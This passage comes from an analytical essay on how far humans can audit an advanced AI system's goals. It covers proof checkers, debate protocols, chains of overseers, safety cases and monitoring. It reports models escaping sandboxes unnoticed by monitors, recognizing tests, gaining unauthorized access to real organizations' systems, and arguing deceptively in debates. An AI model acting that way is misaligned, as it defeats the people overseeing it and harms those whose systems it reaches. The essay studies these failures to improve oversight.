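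Expertise helps in a similar way. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon reported that a chess master could reproduce much of a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds, but did no better than a beginner when the pieces were placed at random. Psychologists call this *chunking*. The master sees a few familiar groups where the beginner sees 25 separate pieces. Jiang makes the same point about language, where a few words can draw on a large body of knowledge that the speakers share. In the earlier notation, an auditor with background $h$ has to take in only $K(g \mid h)$, the length of the goal's description given that background.

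So an experienced engineer might check familiar parts of a system many times faster than the budget suggests. But nobody has years of practice with quantity 417 or the other concepts that a superhuman system may have formed. Expertise can also mislead, because an engineer who recognizes a standard block of code may not notice that one line is different.

A company could also hire more auditors. A thousand people could take in 750 megabytes in a month, and 111,000 people could read a trillion weights in a year. But their findings would be hard to combine. Suppose a thousand auditors divide the printout equally, and two passages are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as an encrypted instruction and its key. If the passages are in random places, the chance that the same person reads both is 1 in 1,000.

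To catch the other 99.9% of such pairs, the auditors have to tell each other what they have read. If each of them summarizes a year's reading on one page, a coordinator can read all thousand pages in about 46 hours. But each page reduces 72 million bits of reading to about 3,000. An auditor who doesn't know that a string of random-looking digits is a key has no reason to include it in the summary. Teams are therefore most useful when each part can be judged separately, as with the list of valve pressures.

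The budget also counts only the time a person needs to take in information, and judging it can take much longer. Bergey and DeDeo give the example of a teacher who says "you did so badly on this exam that your grade is". The next word is very probably "F", so it carries almost no information, but many teachers would hesitate before saying it because a mistake would be serious. An auditor in 1980 could have spent a whole career trying to judge the short goal that depended on Fermat's last theorem.

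### How much communication agreement takes

An auditor could check a goal by asking the system questions as well as by reading a fixed text. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages people and AI systems would have to exchange to agree on what matters.

The model has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ tasks. Each task has a finite number of possible situations, at most $D$, and an objective $f$ that gives every situation a score from 0 to 1. Suppose there is one person, Alice, and one robot, Rob. They start with different beliefs about which situations are likely, and each has different information about the situation they are in. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimate of the score, and update their beliefs after each one. They have reached agreement when

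$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{Alice}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{Rob}}[f]\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

with probability greater than $1-\delta$, for every task. Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

For one task and two agents this simplifies to $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. Suppose Alice and Rob want to agree to within 0.1 with 95% probability, so the second term is 40,000. If each message carries 10 bits, Alice needs about a second for each. Ignoring the constant that the theorem leaves open, the bound gives these times:

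| Yes-or-no facts that describe a situation | Possible situations | Messages | Alice's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 41,000 | 11 hours |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.09 million | 300 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 149 working years |

Each additional fact doubles the number of situations, and a realistic task has far more than 30 facts. The first term of the bound also grows in proportion to the number of tasks and the square of the number of agents.

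These figures are for one method that is guaranteed to work, and a better method might be faster. Nayebi also proves a lower bound on the time any method needs, which grows with the number of tasks and agents however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have. If their computing power is limited and their messages are noisy, the time needed can increase exponentially. Nayebi concludes that people can't expect to align an AI with everything they value at once, and must give a few objectives priority.

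An audit involves two agents, the auditor and one system, and "is this goal acceptable?" could count as a single task, so the model's growth with $M$ and $N$ matters much less than it would for a whole society. The number of situations still matters, but only because Alice and Rob begin with different beliefs. Scott Aaronson had shown earlier that two agents with the same starting beliefs need a number of messages proportional to $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, regardless of the number of situations. In the example, that is about 2,000 messages, or 33 minutes of Alice's time. A language model trained on human writing may start with beliefs close to Alice's on everyday subjects, but its beliefs could be very different on whatever quantity 417 represents.

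The model also assumes that Rob is rational, cooperative and sincere, but much of an audit's purpose is to check whether a system is like that. A deceptive system could reach agreement quickly by telling the auditor what they expect to hear. Alice and Rob also satisfy the condition if they give similar scores, even if both are wrong. An auditor doesn't need agreement, and can finish the job by learning that the system has a terrible goal. They can also examine the system's internals for information beyond what it sends.

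Nayebi's advice about priorities applies to audits more directly than the formulas do, because the auditor's time is limited too. A working year has 120,000 minutes, enough for about 40 tests of 2,995 cases each if each case takes a minute to judge. At one test per value, testing a system's grasp of a thousand human values would take one auditor 25 years, so the auditor would have to decide which 40 to test first.

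## Handing the checking to AI systems and proof checkers

An auditor with time for only 40 tests a year might want machines to do the rest. Mathematicians already do something like this. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People used to need about 40 hours to translate one page of a textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166-page paper would have taken them 132,800 hours, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026).

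### Short statements and long proofs

In December OpenAI published a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere also matches the sphere smoothly. Stating this in Lean takes about 130 characters, as quoted in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). The release contains 327,902 lines of Lean in 1,931 files, and the theorem draws on 1,075 of those files. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need about 1,100 hours to review the whole release, but could read the statement in a minute.

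The statement is short only because the reader already has Lean's mathematical library, which defines terms such as "manifold" and "sphere". People have to trust those definitions too. Rute (2025) shows in *A better Lean checker* that Lean will accept "1 + 0 = 0" if someone has redefined plus as times. In January 2026, a Lean user judged that a public Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). A flawless proof of that version could have left the real problem open.

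People don't have to understand the proof. One of OpenAI's papers gives a second argument for the same Poincaré result, using a theory that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) notes that this second argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!"

### Trusting the checker

A proof checker can be small enough for a person to read. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* presents a 234-line one for teaching. If the checker is sound, a proof it accepts is valid even if a hostile AI system wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises people to treat unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious, write the theorem statement themselves, and run the proof through several independently written checkers.

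The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 tested this advice. It passed both Lean's own checker and a week-old version of an outside checker, although the two checkers had unrelated bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof was constructed so that the outside checker wrongly accepted the part that Lean's checker skipped. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after they learned of the bug, and an up-to-date copy of the outside checker would have caught the false proof.

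Using two independent checkers makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, because an AI system then needs to exploit two bugs instead of one. If each checker accepted one false proof in a million at random, both would accept the same one about once in a trillion. That estimate doesn't hold for an AI system searching for a proof that passes, because it isn't choosing at random and may find the rare case where both checkers fail.

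### What the statement would be for a goal

Lean can also check claims about software. In 2026 an AI system translated a widely used compression program into Lean and proved it correct. The three-line theorem, given in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), is that compressing any file under a gigabyte at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original. Such proofs can still leave gaps. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) discusses two bugs in a Lean-verified program. One was in a part nobody had written a requirement for, and the other was in the underlying software that runs Lean programs.

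An auditor might want to prove the theorem "whatever happens, this system's actions leave people well". Lean can't check a proof of that until someone defines "well" and describes how actions affect people, and no library contains either.

In their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and others proposed organizing this work into three parts. A *specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. AI systems can help write all three, and people can use untrusted systems to search for the proof.

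Critics object that the specification and the world model would themselves be long and open to dispute. Suppose a company wants a guarantee about a machine that prints DNA. "Never print the smallpox genome" would be a useful guarantee, but it covers only one danger. It is fairly easy to specify, since the genome has about 186,000 letters and fits in 47 kilobytes, though the company would also have to rule out close variants. "Never print anything that would harm people" requires a model of how any possible sequence would affect the human body.

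A correct proof about the world model can also be wrong about the world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids are made of molecules. OpenAI's theorem is true of the equations, but no real fluid can move infinitely fast. Similarly, a proof that people stay well in a simplified model of a hospital might not hold in the actual hospital.

### Settling a long question by checking one step

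Many questions about a goal may never be stated formally. People could use debate for these, with two AI systems arguing for opposite answers before a human judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. The first system writes the change, and the second claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function's steps to show that it doesn't, and the second disputes a step that calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's servers run a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the servers run.

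The same method works for long computations. If two systems disagree about the result of a trillion steps, the first states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, and the second says which half contains the mistake. After 40 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. When Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced debate in 2018, they proved that it lets a judge with little computing power correctly answer any question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would take an enormous amount of time. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

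Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can take advantage of this. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test and see that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. This is called an *obfuscated argument*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

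### Prover–estimator debate

The proposed solution lets the honest debater be uncertain. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. An estimator, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They then repeat this on the claim she picked, until a person can judge what is left. Alice scores only to the extent that Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted.

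Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01, and Alice gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with Alice on average using comparable computing power, provided she splits each claim into only a few parts. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of $q \cdot 2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts, which is about 164,000 for five parts and 11 billion for ten. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

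The method also requires Alice's argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in its parts rarely change the conclusion. For example, if 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, a few bad studies won't reverse the majority, but if only 50 do, one bad study could. An honest Alice can lose if her only argument is unstable. This errs on the side of safety, but the auditor might reject a good system.

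Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplify the protocol. Bob now either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random with suitable probabilities. If $\rho$ measures the sensitivity and the debate has $d$ rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

In a debate of five rounds with 99 smaller claims in each, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims. If two-thirds of the studies are in favor, $\rho$ is about 4 and Bob's chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. With one judgment per run and a minute per judgment, that is 51 hours of human work. If only 50 of the 99 studies are in favor, $\rho$ is 50, and the same confidence would take over 900 million runs.

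Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only through answers to questions.

Debate could help the auditor notice something missing from a goal, such as the clause about consciousness, because the second system only has to name it. Debate seems less suited to approving a good goal. If value is fragile, the claim "all 1,000 clauses are right" is false when any one clause is wrong, so $\rho$ is 1,000 and Bob can fairly object that the argument is too sensitive.

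### How well judges do

These theorems assume that people judge the final small claims correctly. In an earlier study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did much better than either the model or the people alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on claims about unfamiliar technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and non-experts chose between them. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Weighted votes by groups of judges were the most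 accurate, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Even after a debate, the individual human judges did only modestly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. AI judges started out more accurate, but debate helped them less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. An auditor who replaced the human judge with a weaker model could therefore lose some of the benefit of debate.

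### AI auditors and the regress

A company could also have an AI agent do the whole audit. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers tested such agents on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward-model biases. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick the right report. Agents have since done better with natural language autoencoders.

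These agents were looking for a goal that researchers had planted, and nobody suspected the agents themselves. In a real audit, the auditing agent's own goal matters too. If a company offers its previous model as the auditor of its new one, somebody must already have audited the previous model, and if that auditor was another AI system, it needs to have been audited as well.

Debate between two AI systems is meant to reduce the need to trust them by making one system's gain the other's loss. This fails if both systems would rather keep the judge ignorant, which is most plausible when they are copies of the same model. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a small proof checker works equally well whatever the goals of whoever wrote the proof, but they help only with claims that people can state formally.

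### Chains of overseers

One reply to the regress is to build up trust gradually. People first check a weak system as thoroughly as they can. That system helps check a slightly stronger one, which helps check the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often this would work. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They then estimated the overseers' success against an opponent rated 400 Elo points higher in general ability, using the best number of intermediate steps:

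| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest rate, but guessing would give 50%. All four rates fall as the opponent gets stronger. The games were simple, and the opponents were only following instructions to deceive, so the percentages are weak evidence about real audits.

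The theory behind the estimates is more informative. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Extra steps make each gap smaller, but they also add chances to fail. To see which effect wins, suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives these chances of success:

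| Steps | Overseer has no advantage | Overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

The overseer's advantage is how much easier the game is for the overseer than for the other side when both are equally capable. Without an advantage, a longer chain makes oversight worse. The overseer might gain one from access to a system's internals or from rerunning the system in many constructed cases.

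The calculation treats the steps as independent, but one failed check could make later checks unreliable. If the third system in a chain has a hidden goal and passes its check, it might approve a fourth system with the same goal, and every later check would then depend on systems working to undermine it. Systems trained on similar data may also miss the same flaws.

The first link is also less secure than it sounds, because people would be trusting a model that seems too weak to deceive them, without having fully checked it. Researchers still struggle to explain even tiny networks fully, and a language model useful enough to help with an audit has billions of parameters.

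Even a good chain has to keep working as companies release new systems. If each new generation has a probability $p$ of escaping control permanently, and generations are a time $\tau$ apart, Engels and colleagues calculate that the chance of having kept control falls to one half after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

With a new generation every three months, a 10% risk per generation gives a half-life of about 20 months. Reducing the risk to 1% extends the half-life to about 17 years.

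## How much understanding different safety judgments need

An explanation that is good enough for one decision can be useless for another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), following the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people can interpret a neural network only to some level of precision, and that they also have to choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to monitor or steer a system may manage with a rougher explanation than someone who wants a guarantee about it. Two people who disagree about whether a goal's description is too long to check may just have different decisions in mind.

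### Four decisions

A company might want the auditor's advice before any of these decisions:

| Decision | What the auditor must know | How faithful the explanation must be | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out one named bad goal | Whether anything in the system pursues that goal | Exact about that goal, rough about the rest | That goal gets through |
| Choose the safer of two models | Which one carries less risk | Can be wrong, if equally wrong about both | The difference in risk between them |
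| Release a model the company can withdraw | How much harm it could do before anyone withdraws it | Right on average, with no disastrous exceptions | The harm done up to that point |
| Grant authority that nobody can take back | How the system will act in every situation it may reach | Right in the worst case | Everything the system goes on to control |

To rule out a named goal, the auditor can leave most of the system unexplained. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the system wants to copy itself to outside computers. They search for this goal and find nothing. If the search catches such goals 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to

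$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

Searches can be much weaker than that. When a single AI agent looked for the hidden goal in the model that Marks and colleagues trained, it succeeded in only 13% of attempts. After one failed search of that quality, the chance that the goal is present would still be 8.8%. Even a perfect search for one goal doesn't rule out any others, including those nobody has thought of.

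Choosing the safer of two models takes less knowledge than judging how safe either one is. Suppose a test finds failure rates of 1% and 3% when the true rates are 10% and 30%. Both figures are badly wrong, but the auditor still picks the safer model. This works only if the test is wrong about both models in the same way. If only one model recognizes tests, it may look safer because it hides more of its failures. Even when the auditor chooses correctly, the chosen model may still be dangerous.

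If the company can withdraw a model, the harm depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. A model that is used ten million times a day and fails once in a million uses will fail about 300 times before the company withdraws it if nobody notices the problem for 30 days. Noticing within a day would reduce that to 10, the same reduction as making the model 30 times more reliable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) treats auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards as separate tasks, so the audit is not the only chance to catch a problem.

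But a company can take months to notice a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. One happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo a break-in, and a company can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

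Some authority is impossible to take back, such as control of the computers that people would need in order to shut the system down. Suppose the company gains $B$ if the system turns out to be safe and loses $L$ if it doesn't. If $p$ is the chance that it isn't safe, handing over control pays on average only if

$$(1-p)B > pL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If the loss is ten times the gain, the company could accept a risk of up to 9%. If the loss is a million times the gain, the risk has to be below one in a million, and nobody can rehearse the handover to measure that risk.

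### Why a one-bit answer can need long evidence

The question "Is this goal acceptable?" has a one-bit answer. A program that prints "yes" is very short, and so is one that prints "no", so the description length of the answer doesn't measure how hard it is to find. In the printout of a million valve pressures, one dangerous pressure is enough to show that the list is unsafe, but to show that it is safe, the auditor has to check all million lines, because any unchecked pressure could be dangerous. The auditor can check fewer only if the pressures are related, for example if the engineers calculated them all from one formula, and then the auditor needs evidence that the engineers did so.

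People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can verify an AI system. Henry Gordon Rice showed in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "attack". Take any program $P$, and write a second program that runs $P$ with its output hidden and then prints "attack". The second program prints "attack" exactly when $P$ finishes, so the algorithm could tell us whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

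The theorem is about a single algorithm that has to work for all programs. An auditor has only one program to check, and the theorem doesn't imply that this program's properties are hard to find out. Programmers can also make programs easy to check, as with the counter that stops the Collatz procedure after 10,000 steps. And an auditor can say "I can't tell" and reject the system. Similarly, compilers, which translate code into a form that a computer can run, routinely reject some harmless programs so that every program they accept has certain properties.

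The theorem doesn't apply to a language model that reads at most 1,000 word pieces and then produces one more. Such a model always finishes, so in principle someone could run it on all $10^{4699}$ possible prompts, but doing so would take too long. No algorithm can settle such questions for every system that can keep running indefinitely with tools and outside storage, though people may still be able to settle them for a particular one.

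### When a small average error is harmless

Let $e(x)$ be how wrong an explanation is about input $x$, from 0 to 1. An average-case claim and a worst-case claim are then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[e(x)] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_x e(x) \le \varepsilon.$$

The average-case claim allows the explanation to be completely wrong about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. If a mistake about $x$ does harm $c(x)$, a decision should depend on the average of $e(x)\,c(x)$.

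Suppose an explanation of an email filter is wrong about one email in 10,000, and each mistake wastes a minute. Someone who gets 100 emails a day loses a minute every 100 days. This small average error is harmless because no single mistake matters much and the mistakes don't fall mainly on important emails. If the mistakes were always about the bank's fraud warnings, the average error would be the same but the harm would be far greater. A hidden goal can also make an explanation's errors rare but concentrated in the cases where they do the most harm.

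So far, a faithful explanation has meant one from which a reader can recover the system's behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioral faithfulness and distinguish it from *explanatory faithfulness*, which is the extent to which an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer, over some distribution of inputs. Suppose people read a system's logs in every test, and the system reports its own mistakes each time. One explanation is that it always reports mistakes, and another is that it first works out whether anyone will read the logs and reports mistakes only if someone will. Both explanations predict the same outputs in these tests, but at most one matches what happens inside the network.

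A system that works out whether anyone will read the logs has to do so during tests too, so an explanation that omits this step is incomplete even if all its predictions are right. An explanation that matches during tests therefore need not leave the same gap, even though the definition refers to a distribution of inputs. This seems to me the strongest reason to look at internals.

The step may involve only a tiny part of the network's activity, so an explanation that leaves it out could still match 99.9% of what happens at every layer.

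### What a clean test record shows

The calculation that gave three million cases for telling two referents apart also works in reverse. If a system passes all of $n$ independent tests, it gives an upper limit on the failure rate $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes a thousand tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. At ten million uses a day, that limit still allows 30,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million clean tests, which is why ARC wants to estimate rare failures from a network's weights.

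The limit applies to the failure rate in tests, and real use may be different. Suppose the system recognizes a share $d$ of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at its real rate $p$ in the rest. The failure rate in tests is then $(1-d)p$, so $n$ clean tests show only that $p$ is below about

$$\frac{3}{(1-d)\,n}.$$

For 10,000 clean tests, this gives:

| Share of tests the system recognizes | Upper limit on its real failure rate |
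|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 30% |
| All | No limit |

More tests help in every row except the last. A system that misbehaves only after seeing something no tester can fake could belong in that row, even if it isn't good at spotting tests.

Failure rates also depend on the setting when a model isn't hiding anything. After finding the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of one per 120 million. Three of the four came from a set of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one per 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access in a separate test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people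 and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The figures cover different models and tasks, but an auditor who relied on the first would badly underestimate the failure rate of a system with internet access.

In the four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A system that takes risks only when it thinks it is in a simulation can therefore still do real harm.

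### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case for an AI system can be that the system is unable to do serious harm, or that people would catch it in time. Neither argument requires anyone to know the system's goal. But the first argument gets weaker as systems improve. In an outside evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Safety cases for more capable systems have to rely more on monitoring or on evidence about what the system is trying to do.

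Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, combines the two. A model has to attempt something harmful and succeed, so the company assessed each part separately. If the chance of an attempt is 1% and the chance of success is 5%, the overall risk is 0.05%. However, a model that hides its intentions well enough to pass the alignment tests may also be unusually good at evading monitors. If its chance of success is really 50%, the risk is ten times higher. Evidence from the models' internals had a minor role. Anthropic said its limited interpretability work on recent models gave it some further reassurance.

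The argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight on purpose. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because a lack of observed misbehavior is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that it may be wrong about covert capabilities and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

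In that report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The company hadn't found a dangerous goal, but it had less reason to rule one out.

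Anthropic again rated the risk as low when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports some of the evidence. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach), Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. A few dozen scenarios are enough to tell 3.1% from 39%, but reliably telling 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 120,000 scenarios for each model. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is therefore probably a tie.

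Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Some of the improvement over Mythos 5 could come from recognizing tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that readouts of the model's internal activity linked awareness of testing to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. One way to find out would be to suppress the internal signs of test recognition, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

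In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the low rating but says Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". Mowshowitz asks what result from the biology tests would have changed the decision, and the same question applies to misalignment. Mowshowitz describes the misalignment assessment as a "delta", an update to the previous one. Comparing each model with the last is easier than judging it from scratch, but small increases add up. If each of ten successive models is 20% riskier than the one before, the last is about six times as risky as the model the company originally assessed.

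### Monitoring gets harder

A company that plans to withdraw a model if something goes wrong must be able to detect when it does. Many monitors do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, but expects written reasoning to become less useful for this as models become more intelligent. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

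AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that this is already happening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models AISI tested had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

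AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

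In 96% of episodes in another test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. If that suspicion had made it behave perfectly in all of those episodes, 10,000 clean tests would put an upper limit of 0.75% on its real failure rate, instead of 0.03%. The model may not have acted on its suspicion every time, so the true effect could be much smaller. But an auditor who doesn't know the size of the effect can't tell which limit applies.

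### Drugs and bridges

People approve many things that they only partly understand. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Regulators rely on trials, and the $3/n$ limit also applies to them. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, and rarer side effects may show up only after the drug goes on sale. Troglitazone, another diabetes drug, went on sale in the United States in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 after some patients suffered liver failure.

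Engineers can't describe every flaw in a bridge's steel, so they design the bridge to carry well over the heaviest load they expect. This margin works because the loads from trucks and wind aren't chosen to strain the weakest bolt. A similar margin is less reliable for an AI system, which might compare a million plans and find one that gets past its weakest safeguard.

The comparison supports releasing an AI system that is only partly understood if the company can withdraw it and would notice a problem in time. It fails in that an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas metformin has the same effect on patients inside and outside a trial, and a bridge doesn't become stronger during a load test.

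Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, because people had programmed them to recognize emissions tests. In 2015 US regulators announced that the cars' software turned the pollution controls fully on in the laboratory, and that some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment on ordinary roads, where the software didn't recognize that the cars were being tested.

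Auditors can likewise make their tests more like ordinary use. A system that can never rule out that it is being tested may then behave well all the time, whatever its goal, while people can still correct it. Giving it authority that nobody can take back would remove that reason to behave well, so even a long record of good behavior before the handover would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.
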